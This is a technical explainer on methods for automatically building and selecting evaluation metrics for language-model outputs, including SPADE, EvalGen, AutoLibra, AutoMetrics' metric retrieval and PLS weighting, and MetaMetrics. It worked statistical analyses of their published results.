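An output fails if any one assertion flags it, so each extra assertion can catch more bad outputs but also fail more good ones. SPADE looks for the smallest set of assertions that reaches a required coverage and stays under a limit on false failures.

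Choosing assertions by the mistakes they catch in labelled outputs goes wrong if those outputs don't include every kind of mistake. If none of them is too long, for example, a good length check catches nothing and seems useless. SPADE can compensate by also penalizing a selection for each assertion it leaves out, unless the selected assertions make that one redundant. In tests on nine applications, with about 75 labelled outputs each, this version chose 14% fewer assertions than simpler methods and had a 21% lower false failure rate.

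SPADE takes its criteria from the developer's prompt edits, so they cover what the developer thought to ask for, which may not include everything users care about. The labels on good and bad examples only help it choose among assertions, although Ryan and colleagues describe it as generating assertions from those examples.

EvalGen builds on SPADE and involves the developer more. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the current prompt, and the developer edits the list. While GPT-4 writes several possible assertions for each criterion, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the assertion that agrees best with those grades. It measures agreement as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate.

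Shankar and colleagues compared the two systems on the 100 product descriptions, of which 49 were bad. EvalGen's four assertions caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, which gives

2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66.

SPADE's nine assertions also wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, but they caught only 49% of the bad ones, for a score of 0.54. One assertion searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen had a language model check whether the description was entirely positive. EvalGen also needed only 16 graded outputs, while SPADE had all 100. But the researchers who graded the descriptions were on the team that chose EvalGen's criteria, so they may have known better than an ordinary user which criteria would matter. A checker that rejects 39% of good descriptions would also still annoy most developers.

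### When the grader changes

The nine practitioners who tried EvalGen mostly liked its suggested criteria, and one said they helped with writer's block. But they had trouble with criteria drift, in which grading changed both the list of criteria and the meaning of those already on it. One participant who graded before choosing criteria discovered rules that the prompt didn't contain. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing.

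Participants were divided on whether the finished assertions aligned with their grades. Their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

Criteria drift is a problem for AutoMetrics, which treats the ratings as fixed. Suppose someone rates 40 travel plans and becomes stricter about budgets halfway through. Two equally expensive plans could then end up in different lists, and the model would look for a difference between the plans to explain a change in the rater's standard. Developers can reduce the problem by reading the generated criteria, regrading the early outputs and running the system again.

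### Criteria from written comments

Written comments remove some of the guesswork, because people name at least part of what they liked or disliked. *AutoLibra* uses comments on AI agents, including the collaborative agents from which Ryan and colleagues took their travel plans. One user praised an agent for a consistent itinerary but complained that it froze in the last few minutes. GPT-4o splits this comment into a positive remark, which it links to the agent's 20-day plan for the Maldives, and a negative remark, which it links to the freezing. Someone who saw only the finished plan could not tell that the agent had frozen.

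A second model, o3-mini, then groups similar remarks from many comments. For example, a complaint about freezing and praise for a quick reply can go in the same group because both concern responsiveness. Each group becomes a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. AutoLibra first tried a standard statistical clustering method, which mostly grouped the remarks by task instead of by behaviour.

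An LLM judge then marks each agent's work as good, bad or not applicable on every metric, and another model matches those verdicts to the original remarks. This gives two measures of the whole set:

coverage = remarks with a matching verdict / all remarks

redundancy = verdicts with no matching remark / all verdicts

AutoLibra measures coverage of people's remarks, whereas SPADE measures coverage of bad outputs. AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and picks the least redundant set. It then repeats the search with set sizes close to that set's until the result settles.

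The best sets covered between 60% and 88% of the remarks, depending on the dataset, and coverage fell by less than five percentage points on comments that the system had not used. Removing the examples of behaviour reduced coverage by up to 30% on the collaborative agents. Single-criterion judges in AutoMetrics get no such examples, which may be a weakness.

Redundancy is a less convincing measure. If a judge correctly flags that an agent ignored the budget but the user didn't mention that problem, the verdict counts as redundant. People rarely list everything they noticed, so some of these verdicts are probably useful.

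People who checked samples of AutoLibra's output fully agreed with 95% of the links between remarks and behaviour, 92% of the judge's verdicts and 90% of the matches. They did not check the grouping directly, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 remarks by hand. Five of AutoLibra's developers, who were told to be specific, wrote the comments for all but the collaborative agents. Ordinary users may write vaguer comments or none at all.

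### Changing the backbone model

A language model usually has to apply the criteria, however a system finds them. Ryan and colleagues report that metrics made with one model perform worse when another model runs them, but they don't give figures for the loss.

The loss has several likely causes. AutoMetrics chooses the examples for one judge by how well they work with a particular model, and MIPROv2 chooses the prompt for another judge in the same way. The regression also chooses and weights criteria using that model's scores. Kendall's tau falls when the new model puts the plans in a different order, for example if the old model gave most weight to food in the cultural rubric and the new one counts links. If the new model scored every plan one point lower, tau would stay the same.

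The comparison of generators shows that a method can work with one model and fail completely with another, even when AutoMetrics makes new metrics for each. For one rating of agents that analyse tables, the examples-based judge reached a tau of 0.890 with Qwen3-32B but exactly 0 in all five runs with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini gave every output the same score. The comparison doesn't measure how much worse a finished metric performs when it is moved to another model.

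*AutoLibra* describes its metrics as robust to a change of model. That claim refers to replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent playing a puzzle game, not as the judge.

Ryan and colleagues therefore advise running AutoMetrics again when a better model comes out, rather than using the new model with the old metrics. A team has to keep its rated outputs to do this, since the system uses them to write and weight new criteria. A team that tracks quality over time should also score some old outputs with the new metric, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the product or the metric.

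## Finding relevant metrics in the bank

After AutoMetrics generates its own metrics, it selects stored ones to run with them. Running all 48 would take too many resources, so the system first searches the bank, with the task description as the query and the metric cards as the documents. The new metrics go through the same search, and by default AutoMetrics keeps the top 30 overall.

ColBERT, a text-search model, first compares the query with every card and narrows the set. The backbone model then reads and ranks the remaining cards. Ryan and colleagues give it the task description, the rating to predict (such as helpfulness), and the number of metrics to return. In the prompt, they stress that the model must write "SelfBLEU" and not "Self-BLEU", because the software looks for an exact match. They also tell the model to return very nearly the requested number of metrics, since "more extensive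 filtering" comes later.

That later filtering is the regression, which can drop a metric but can't bring back one that the search missed.

### Three ways to search the cards

Ryan and colleagues tried three kinds of search for the initial selection of metrics. BM25, a long-established formula, scores each document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, and each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 is fast, but it doesn't count "travel" on a card as a match for "trip" in the query.

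Single-vector search avoids that problem. A language model turns each card into one vector and does the same with the query, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Faiss, a software library, then finds the cards nearest to the query. The drawback is that one vector has to represent everything on the card, including the formula, the software and the further reading.

ColBERT compares texts word by word, as BERTScore does. It pairs each word in the query with the most similar word on the card and adds up the similarities:

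score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of a query word and dⱼ is the vector of a word on the card. With ColBERT, "trip" can match "travel", and a long card can still score high when only one of its sentences is relevant.

All three methods can retrieve a metric for a task that its card warns against. The BLEU card mentions dialogue only in a warning not to use BLEU for it, but a query about dialogue still matches the word. A language model that reads the card is much more likely to tell a warning from a recommendation, which is a good reason for the second stage.

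### Scoring a search

To test the searches, Ryan and colleagues ran every stored metric on labelled development data and ranked the metrics by their tau with the human ratings. They then used recall and NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) to measure how well each search, without access to the ratings, placed the same metrics near the top.

Suppose a bank holds four metrics, and a search returns them in this order:

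| Position in the results | Metric | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.20 |
| 2 | D | 0.00 |
| 3 | A | 0.30 |
| 4 | C | 0.10 |

Evidently AI defines recall@K as the share of all relevant items that appear in the top K results, averaged over queries. If A and B are the relevant metrics here, recall@1 is 0.5 because the first result is one of the two. Recall@3 is 1 because both are in the top three, regardless of their order.

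NDCG does take order into account. It gives each result a value g, divides that value by a number that grows with the position, and compares the total with the best total possible:

DCG@K = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to K

NDCG@K = DCG@K / DCG@K of the ideal order

With tau as the value, NDCG@1 in the example is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. For the top three results, the search gets 0.20 + 0 + 0.30/2 = 0.35. The ideal order (A, B, C) gets 0.30 + 0.20/1.58 + 0.10/2 = 0.476, so NDCG@3 is 0.74.

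Ryan and colleagues don't state which metrics they count as relevant for recall, but these are presumably the five with the highest tau in each test case. All 56 recall figures they publish are multiples of 1/170, allowing for rounding, as they would be with 34 test cases and five relevant metrics in each. The standard deviations for recall@1 also fit this reading.

### Which search worked best

These are the averages with Qwen3-32B as the language model:

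| Search | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.208 | 0.342 | 0.224 | 0.788 |
| Single-vector (Faiss) | 0.103 | 0.227 | 0.171 | 0.694 |
| ColBERT | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.212 | 0.776 |
| Language model, all cards | 0.310 | 0.396 | 0.294 | 0.641 |
| BM25, then model | 0.316 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.665 |
| Single-vector, then model | 0.164 | 0.324 | 0.247 | 0.600 |
| ColBERT, then model | 0.403 | 0.462 | 0.329 | 0.694 |

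Ryan and colleagues made 16 comparisons, using two measures, four list lengths and two backbone models. ColBERT followed by a language model was best in 14, counting a tie with BM25 followed by a language model as a win. But the comparisons are far from independent. For example, recall@5 and recall@10 are computed from the same ranking.

With five relevant metrics per case, a recall@5 of 0.329 means the top five results contained, on average, 1.6 of the five best metrics. Five random picks would contain about 0.5 of them if drawn from the whole bank, and 1.3 if drawn from the 19 reference-free metrics. The search clearly does better than chance on the whole bank, but it may not do much better on tasks without reference answers.

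Filtering the cards with ColBERT first seems to improve the ranking as well as save computation. The model ranked the metrics better when it received ColBERT's selection than when it received every card at once, perhaps because a shorter prompt makes cards easier to compare. But filtering with single-vector search gave worse results than giving the model every card, since the model can't rank a card it never receives.

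The chosen method lost two comparisons, both at recall@20, and these are arguably the most relevant of the 16. AutoMetrics keeps 30 metrics and then uses regression to choose among them, so their order hardly matters as long as the good ones are on the list. With Qwen3-32B, plain BM25 found 3.9 of the five best metrics in its top 20, against 3.5 for ColBERT followed by the model. With GPT-4o-mini, ColBERT alone had a recall of 0.800, against 0.759 for ColBERT followed by the model. The language model improves the top of the list but seems to lose some good metrics further down. It may rank them too low, return too few names, or misspell some. The last two would explain the insistent prompt.

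### What the spread means for one task

The average NDCG@1 is 0.403, with a standard deviation of 0.387. NDCG normally runs from 0 to 1, so the results cover most of the possible range. On some tasks the top-ranked metric was about as good as any in the bank, and on others it was nearly worthless. A developer can therefore learn very little from the average about how well the search will do on one new task.

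The searches may differ on average even though their scores vary widely across tasks. The chosen method scores 0.09 higher than BM25 followed by the model, and with 34 cases, the standard error of the mean is 0.387 / √34, or about 0.07. A proper test would compare the two searches case by case, but the published results include only averages and standard deviations.

The smaller gaps are less reliable. ColBERT on its own doesn't use the backbone model, so its results should be the same whichever model a run uses. But its recall@5 is 0.212 in the Qwen3-32B results and 0.247 in the GPT-4o-mini results. That difference of 0.035 is twice ColBERT's lead over BM25 on the same measure when each is followed by Qwen3-32B.

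The "true" ranking of the metrics, which is used to judge the search, is also noisy. For travel plans, it depends on a few dozen ratings at most, so some of the five best metrics may be there by luck, and no search could find those from their cards.

### How many metrics to retrieve

Ryan and colleagues also tested the search as part of the whole system. They varied k, the number of metrics retrieved, and used the regression to select five of them each time. The table shows tau on development data with Qwen3-32B and 95% confidence intervals over five runs. In the last column, the search used a one-sentence description of each metric instead of its full card.

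| Task | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 20, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.257 ± 0.03 | 0.245 ± 0.02 | 0.286 ± 0.02 | 0.275 ± 0.02 | 0.281 ± 0.04 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.336 ± 0.03 | 0.352 ± 0.01 | 0.378 ± 0.01 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | 0.328 ± 0.02 |
| Product descriptions | 0.414 ± 0.12 | 0.469 ± 0.06 | 0.522 ± 0.02 | 0.474 ± 0.03 | 0.427 ± 0.09 |
| Code edits | 0.124 ± 0.02 | 0.128 ± 0.01 | 0.141 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.134 ± 0.01 |
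| Travel plans | 0.385 ± 0.04 | 0.371 ± 0.02 | 0.302 ± 0.06 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.292 ± 0.06 |

Tau rises with every increase in k for only two of the five tasks, chatbot replies and code edits. For simplified sentences and product descriptions it peaks at k = 20, although the intervals at 20 and 30 overlap. Ryan and colleagues therefore overstate the trend when they describe a "roughly linear growth" in tau as k rises, with the travel plans from the CoGym dataset as the only exception. Averaged over the five tasks, tau is 0.303 at k = 5, 0.313 at 10, 0.326 at 20 and 0.323 at 30. Using 20 or 30 does seem better than using 5 on most tasks, but these results don't support choosing 30 over 20.

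Travel plans show the opposite pattern, with the best result at k = 5. When the search returns five metrics and the regression can keep up to five, the regression does little more than set their weights. On this task, choosing metrics by their cards worked better than choosing them by how well they matched the ratings. One explanation is that with only 37 rated plans to train on, a stored metric can easily match the ratings by chance. Ryan and colleagues point out that the top five results are often metrics the system has just written, so a short list keeps most of the doubtful stored ones out of the regression.

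They also report that full cards beat one-sentence descriptions on all five tasks. The cards' averages are higher on all five, but by 0.01 or less on three, and the intervals overlap on every task except chatbot replies (0.378 against 0.328). If cards made no difference, they would still come out ahead on all five tasks about one time in 32. The cards probably help a little, because they give the model much more information. It is less obvious that the gain justifies the work of writing 48 of them, though people can use the cards too.

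### How little the default settings remove

For a task without reference answers, the two-stage search chooses 30 metrics from 36 candidates, so it removes only six. The candidates are the 17 generated metrics and the 19 stored ones that can run without references.

This count assumes that the software excludes metrics that need a reference before it searches. Neither the paper nor the toolkit's documentation confirms this, but the retrieval results are some evidence for it. For single-vector search, recall@20 averaged 0.694 with a standard deviation of 0.427, close to the largest possible for that average. So the search found nearly all of the five best metrics in many cases and almost none in the rest. This would happen if some tasks had only 19 metrics to search, because a list of 20 would include them all.

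On the same assumption, the search always keeps at least 13 of the 19 stored metrics, even if the model ranks all 17 generated ones first. Only 12 of the 19 are general enough to suit a travel plan, so the search has to keep at least one metric designed for another task. Ryan and colleagues show a similar case in their pipeline diagram. In its travel-planning example, the search drops a toxicity classifier and a generated criterion on safety and health, but keeps SummaQA, which scores a summary against its source text. The regression then removes SummaQA.

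The number of candidates depends on the task and on how many rated outputs the user has:

| Situation | Candidates | Dropped at k = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer rated outputs | 17 generated | none |
| More than 100, no reference answers | 17 generated + 19 stored | 6 |
| More than 100, with reference answers | 17 generated + 48 stored | 35 |

The toolkit skips the bank for small datasets, so a developer with 72 rated travel plans gets no benefit from the search. The search is most useful to developers who have several hundred rated outputs and a reference answer for each.

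The candidate metrics can also vary between computers. Ryan and colleagues explain in the toolkit's documentation that the software skips any metric whose supporting packages are missing and only issues a warning. Two teams with the same data could therefore get different metrics because one of them hadn't installed the software for reward models.

Four of the five tasks have no reference answers, which leaves so few candidate metrics that at k = 30 the system was running nearly all of them. The finding that larger k is better therefore mostly means that these tasks do better when the search excludes fewer metrics. The reason to search is to save computation, but at the default settings it doesn't save much. The model is instructed to rank metrics by relevance, with no instruction to consider how much computation they need, and the large reward models are relevant to most tasks and need a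 lot of it.

### Relevant metrics and predictive ones

A more basic limit is that the search retrieves metrics whose cards fit the task, while the developer needs metrics that predict the ratings. The two sets often overlap, since a card that recommends a metric for dialogue is some evidence that the metric will work on dialogue. But the people who write a card can't know what raters on a new task will care about.

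In one run on simplified sentences, AutoMetrics retrieved ParaScoreFree, which is meant to reward a paraphrase for keeping the meaning while changing the wording. Higher scores went with lower human ratings, even though those qualities seem desirable in a simplified sentence. The regression kept the metric with a weight of −1.61, almost as large in magnitude as the highest positive weight, 1.71. The metric's card was good enough to get a useful metric onto the list, but anyone relying on the card alone would have treated higher scores as better.

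The search can also miss a useful metric, which is harder to notice. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a stored metric that tracks length might predict people's ratings of chatbot replies quite well. But if its card doesn't mention helpfulness, the search could rank it last, and nobody would find out that it predicts those ratings.

Ryan and colleagues suggest that a better search might use records of how metrics performed on earlier tasks, and that five well-chosen metrics could then do as well as 30. Past performance would be a better guide than a metric's card to how well the metric will work on a new task. But this search would need a large collection of past tasks with human ratings, and the new task would have to resemble some of them.

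### Other ways to recommend a metric

DeepEval's fixed questions share the main weakness of this search, because they too recommend metrics without checking them against anyone's ratings.

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the choice to a language model. A user types a request, such as a test of general knowledge with some light reasoning, and the system finds suitable benchmarks, prepares the data and picks the metrics. If the benchmark's settings already specify metrics, One-Eval uses those. Otherwise it gives the model a prompt containing every metric in its registry, rules for choosing among them, a description of the task and some sample data. The model labels each metric it picks as primary, secondary or diagnostic. In the prompt's example for school maths problems, the primary metric is a numerical match, and the share of responses with a readable answer is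 a diagnostic one. If the model fails to produce a valid plan, the system picks metrics by fixed rules.

Unlike AutoMetrics, this method has no initial filter, so the whole registry has to fit in the prompt. The model can recommend any number of metrics, and no regression follows to remove the bad ones. But the model is given sample data, whereas the ranking prompt in AutoMetrics contains only descriptions. A few real travel plans might help a model identify that the data lacks the inputs a summarisation metric needs.

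Shen and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests, and 84 led to a complete plan without human help. Only one of the 85 requests that reached the choice of metrics failed there. This suggests the software is reliable, but it is little evidence that the metrics are good, because the fixed rules are meant to supply some whenever the model doesn't. The test didn't compare the chosen metrics with human ratings, so it can't show whether One-Eval chooses better metrics than AutoMetrics.

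AutoMetrics could borrow the relevance threshold that One-Eval uses when it searches for benchmarks. One-Eval scores each of 77 stored benchmarks for relevance and treats those below the threshold as marginal. If too few pass, it looks for more on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets. AutoMetrics has no such threshold when it searches for metrics, so it selects 30 even if fewer than 30 in the bank suit the task.

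## Choosing and weighting metrics by regression

The search gives AutoMetrics up to 30 metrics, some of which may not suit the task. AutoMetrics then uses the human labels to select metrics and combine them into one score. Ryan and colleagues do both with partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that can handle many overlapping predictors and few observations.

Ordinary regression would work badly here. It picks the weights that bring its predictions closest to the labels, and with enough predictors it can fit almost any set of labels. With the 37 rated travel plans used for training, an ordinary regression on 30 metrics of pure noise would still explain about 30/36, or 83%, of the variation in the ratings, but its predictions for new plans would be worthless. Also, when two metrics give nearly the same scores, ordinary regression can't separate their effects, so it may give one a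 large positive weight and the other a large negative one.

### The procedure

AutoMetrics goes through five steps:

1. Run the retrieved metrics on the labelled outputs and standardise their scores.
2. Fit a PLS regression with one component to all the metrics.
3. Rank the metrics by the absolute size of their weights and keep the top n, which is five by default.
4. Fit the regression again on those n metrics.
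5. Drop any generated metric that has a negative weight.

Standardising puts the metrics on a common scale. The software subtracts a metric's average from each of its scores and divides the result by the metric's standard deviation. If a judge gives travel plans 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then a plan that scored 4 gets a standardised score of 1. Without this step, a metric that runs from 0 to 100 would outweigh a judge that scores from 1 to 5 just because its numbers are bigger.

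PLS then looks for a weighted sum of the metrics that rises and falls with the labels. Let X be a table of standardised scores, with a row for each output and a column for each metric, and let y be the column of labels. The weights are

w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², over all w with ‖w‖ = 1

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The condition ‖w‖ = 1 means that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without it, doubling all the weights would always look like an improvement. The weighted sum t and the predicted labels ŷ are

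t = Xw*

ŷ = tβ, where β = tᵀy / tᵀt

Here t contains one number per output, and β converts these numbers to the scale of the labels. Standardised scores average zero, so ŷ is a difference from the average label, and adding that average gives a predicted rating. "One component" means that the method uses only one weighted sum, though PLS can add further sums to predict whatever the first one missed.

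### What the weights amount to

With one component, the best weights have a simple formula. The covariance of the weighted sum with the labels is just each metric's own covariance with the labels, multiplied by its weight and added up:

cov(Xw, y) = w · c, where c = Xᵀy / N

N is the number of labelled outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w · c)² is at most ‖w‖²‖c‖², and it reaches that maximum only when w lies along c. Since ‖w‖ must be 1, the solution is

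w* = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

(Reversing all the signs gives the same squared covariance, but β then changes sign as well and the predictions stay the same.)

Every standardised metric has a standard deviation of 1, so its covariance with the labels is its correlation r with them, multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels. That last number is the same for every metric and cancels out, which leaves

w*ⱼ = rⱼ / √(Σₖ rₖ²)

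The first ranking therefore orders metrics by their absolute correlation with the labels. AutoMetrics would get the same top five if it computed each metric's correlation separately and sorted by absolute value. For thumbs-up/thumbs-down data, the ranking depends only on the gap between a metric's average standardised scores on liked and disliked outputs.

The second fit changes only the overall scale of the weights. A metric's correlation with the labels doesn't depend on which other metrics are present, so the five selected metrics keep the same weights relative to one another. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the outputs, so Kendall's tau would be the same without the second fit.

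This formula uses Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, whereas Ryan and colleagues judge the finished metric by Kendall's tau. The two measures usually agree, but a single extreme score, such as the perplexity of a garbled text, can change a Pearson correlation a lot while barely affecting tau. A stored metric that occasionally produces extreme values could therefore be selected or rejected because of one output.

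Suppose that three standardised metrics have covariances of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 with standardised labels. The squares of the covariances add up to 0.62, and dividing each covariance by the square root of that sum, 0.787, gives the weights. The last column shows the same calculation with an exact copy of metric A added to the bank.

| Metric | Covariance with labels | Weight | Weight with a copy of A |
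|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Copy of A | 0.6 | – | 0.61 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

Without the copy, a plan with standardised scores of 1 on A, −0.5 on B and 2 on C has a weighted sum t of 0.762 − 0.318 − 0.254 = 0.19. If the three metrics are uncorrelated, β is 0.787, and the plan's predicted rating is 0.15 standard deviations above average.

### Near-copies

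The copy of A gets the same weight as A because the formula never compares the metrics with one another. Adding the copy raises the total weight of A from 1.2 to 2.4 times that of B, even though the copy adds no new information to the bank. If the system keeps only two metrics, it keeps A and its copy and drops B.

That is usually a bad trade. Suppose the second version of A is a near-copy, such as a judge with a slightly different wording of the same criterion, and correlates with A at 0.9, while A and B correlate at only 0.3. A alone has a correlation of 0.60 with the labels. Adding the near-copy raises that to just 0.62, because averaging the two judges removes only a little of the noise. Adding B instead raises it to 0.69, even though B is the weaker metric.

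PLS copes with overlapping metrics in the sense that its weights stay stable, but it doesn't remove the overlap. Ryan and colleagues' published run on travel plans shows the effect:

| Metric kept for travel plans | Coefficient | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and local integration (rubric) | 0.196 | 21.8% |
| Cultural and local experiences (single criterion) | 0.193 | 21.4% |
| Accommodation options | 0.182 | 20.2% |
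| Examples-based judge | 0.167 | 18.6% |
| Feasibility and realism | 0.162 | 18.0% |

The two cultural metrics have 43% of the weight between them. Much of that share comes from counting one idea twice, so a developer could easily overestimate how much travellers care about local culture. If AutoMetrics had kept only the rubric, culture would have had 28% of the weight among the remaining four metrics. Dropping the other cultural metric would also have left room for a new one, perhaps on the traveller's budget, which isn't the main subject of any of the five.

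The same thing happened with simplified sentences, where the final five metrics included both a readability judge and a rubric on clarity and readability. Such overlap is probably common, because one backbone model writes all the criteria from the same rated examples.

The shares are also nearly equal. The largest coefficient for travel plans is only 1.2 times the smallest, and for simplified sentences the ratio is less than 1.1. We would expect this from taking the top five of 30 metrics by correlation, since those five tend to have similar correlations. In these runs, the finished metric is close to a plain average of five standardised scores, with the sign reversed for any metric with a negative weight.

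A metric can get a large weight even if the quality it measures did not affect the ratings, because the formula uses each metric's correlation with the labels without holding the other metrics fixed. If users prefer detailed plans, and detailed plans tend to list more hotels, "Accommodation options" will get a substantial weight even if nobody cared about the hotels.

### Why some metrics may count against an output

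Because the ranking ignores signs, a metric with a correlation of −0.4 ranks above one with 0.3. The next step depends on where the metric came from.

A generated metric should describe something people liked, so higher scores should go with better ratings. AutoMetrics drops any generated metric whose regression weight is negative. The backbone model may have misread the examples, the judge may be applying the criterion badly, or the relationship may be due to chance.

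A stored metric can measure something that is good for one task and bad for another. A high Flesch-Kincaid grade level, for instance, should count against a simplified sentence. Ryan and colleagues point out that length can count against a text when people are rating conciseness. AutoMetrics therefore lets stored metrics keep negative weights, such as ParaScoreFree's −1.61.

The filter removed two of the five metrics in a run on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated airline customers. The training data came from only 25 tasks, and the agent attempted each one eight times. Ryan and colleagues suggest that with so few tasks, metrics probably begin to fit quirks of the data. In their main experiments the filter seems to have removed nothing, since they count 125 recommended metrics from 25 runs, the full five per run.

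Because the filter runs after the selection, the next-best candidate does not replace a dropped metric. The τ-bench run ended with three metrics, although the settings called for 30 generated ones. Filtering first and then taking the top five would avoid this problem.

The filter can also discard a real finding about what users prefer. For example, the cultural rubric rewards links to local resources, but travellers might dislike a plan cluttered with links. A judge that rewarded links would then get a negative weight and be dropped, and the developer would never learn why. Listing the dropped metrics in the final report would help.

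### Metrics that match by luck

A high correlation can also arise by chance. The correlation between a useless metric and N labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1). For 37 labels that is about 0.17, so a single useless metric is unlikely to correlate strongly. But AutoMetrics chooses the best of up to 30 metrics, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely.

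The typical size of the luckiest correlation follows from a short calculation. If the metrics are independent and their chance correlations are roughly normal, the probability that all 30 stay within m standard deviations of zero is P(|Z| < m)³⁰, where Z is a standard normal variable. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest one:

P(|Z| < m) = 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 0.977, so m ≈ 2.28

largest |r| ≈ 2.28 / √(N − 1)

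| Labels | Typical largest correlation among 30 useless metrics |
|---|---|
| 37 (travel plans) | 0.38 |
| 57 (product descriptions) | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.26 |
| 640 | 0.09 |

Noise could fill the other places on the list too, because with 37 labels the fifth-luckiest of the 30 would typically have a correlation of about 0.24. If all five stayed in, as stored metrics would, then by a rough calculation their combined score would have a correlation of nearly 0.6 with those 37 labels, but about zero with new ones.

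Real metrics overlap, so 30 of them provide fewer than 30 independent chances of a spurious correlation. But even with 10 independent metrics, the largest chance correlation with 37 labels would typically be about 0.3, which is not much lower than with 30. Overlap also means that when one metric correlates with the labels by chance, its near-copies do too, and several of them can be selected together.

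Whether this matters depends on how good the useful metrics are. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to a tau of about 0.25. Single-criterion judges written with Qwen3-32B averaged 0.43 on travel plans, so most of them should rank above useless metrics that score well by chance. The best ready-made metric reached only 0.07, and with 37 labels a metric that weak is almost impossible to tell from noise. The sign filter helps a little because about half of the useless generated metrics will have negative weights, but it does not protect against useless stored metrics.

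The labels also have to be independent. On τ-bench, eight attempts at each of 25 tasks make 200 labelled attempts, for which the formula gives 0.16. But attempts at the same task resemble one another. If they were identical, the right N would be 25, and the formula would give 0.46. The real figure must be between the two.

### Warnings and human review

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that regression with many predictors and few labels can produce such accidental matches, and they add two safeguards. The first is a warning in the final report if the correlation between the recommended metric and the human labels isn't statistically significant (p > 0.05).

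The warning is nearly useless if the test uses the same labels that AutoMetrics used to choose the metrics. Among 30 independent useless metrics, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one passes at the 5% level, and a combination of the five that did best by chance would pass easily.

Labels that weren't used to select the metric give a fair test of it, but a small team has few to spare. With 20 such ratings and no ties, tau must exceed about 0.32 to be significant, so a metric with a true tau of 0.3 would trigger the warning about half the time. This is still better than no warning, as long as the developer understands that the cause may be too few labels rather than a bad metric.

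The second safeguard is human review. Ryan and colleagues call it essential and recommend that experts in the task remove metrics that matched the ratings by chance and that the software missed. An expert would quickly spot a summarisation metric in a list for travel plans. Generated metrics are harder to check because a language model wrote them to sound relevant. "Accommodation options" is a sensible criterion for a travel plan, whether or not it influenced the ratings. Running the system again on a different part of the labelled data would also help, since a criterion that reappears is less likely to be an accident.

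### How many metrics to keep

Ryan and colleagues tested five values of n, each time starting from 30 retrieved metrics. The table shows tau on development data using Qwen3-32B, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Task | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.232 ± 0.08 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.275 ± 0.02 | 0.309 ± 0.01 | 0.268 ± 0.03 |
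| Chatbot replies | 0.393 ± 0.00 | 0.389 ± 0.02 | 0.387 ± 0.00 | 0.358 ± 0.01 | 0.350 ± 0.01 |
| Product descriptions | 0.353 ± 0.23 | 0.503 ± 0.10 | 0.474 ± 0.03 | 0.461 ± 0.05 | 0.498 ± 0.04 |
| Code edits | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.147 ± 0.01 | 0.153 ± 0.01 |
| Travel plans | 0.356 ± 0.00 | 0.302 ± 0.04 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.297 ± 0.05 | 0.361 ± 0.02 |

The best number of metrics depends on the task. It is 1 for chatbot replies, 3 for product descriptions, 10 for simplified sentences and 20 for the other two tasks. Ryan and colleagues chose 5, although it is never the best, because it came second on two tasks, its results varied little between runs, and it costs less to use than 10 or 20.

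Averaged over the five tasks, tau is 0.296 for one metric, 0.320 for three, 0.323 for five, 0.314 for ten and 0.326 for 20. All but the single-metric result are practically the same. Keeping 20 of the 30 metrics does as well as keeping five, partly because PLS gives the weaker metrics smaller weights. Choosing five is therefore preferable mainly because the developer has to run every chosen metric on every future output.

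On some tasks, the results of using a single metric vary widely between runs. For product descriptions, the interval is ±0.23, presumably because different judges ranked first in different runs. For chatbot replies, code edits and travel plans, the interval rounds to zero. This suggests that the same stored metric ranked first in every run, since AutoMetrics generates new judges each time.

### How MetaMetrics combines metrics

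Other ways of combining metrics do take overlap into account. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) combines only existing metrics. It first scales each metric from 0 to 1 and reverses those for which a lower score is better. PLS instead learns each metric's direction from the labels. This allowed it to find the unexpected negative weight for ParaScoreFree, but the sign of a weight can also be due to chance.

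Winata and colleagues offer two ways to fit the combination. The first is a weighted sum, as in AutoMetrics, but they usually choose the weights to maximise Kendall's tau itself. No formula gives the best weights, because tau changes only when two outputs swap places in the ranking. They therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few sets of weights, measures tau for each, and fits a statistical model that predicts tau for untried weights. It then tests a set whose predicted tau is either high or uncertain, updates the model and repeats, for 100 rounds on most tasks.

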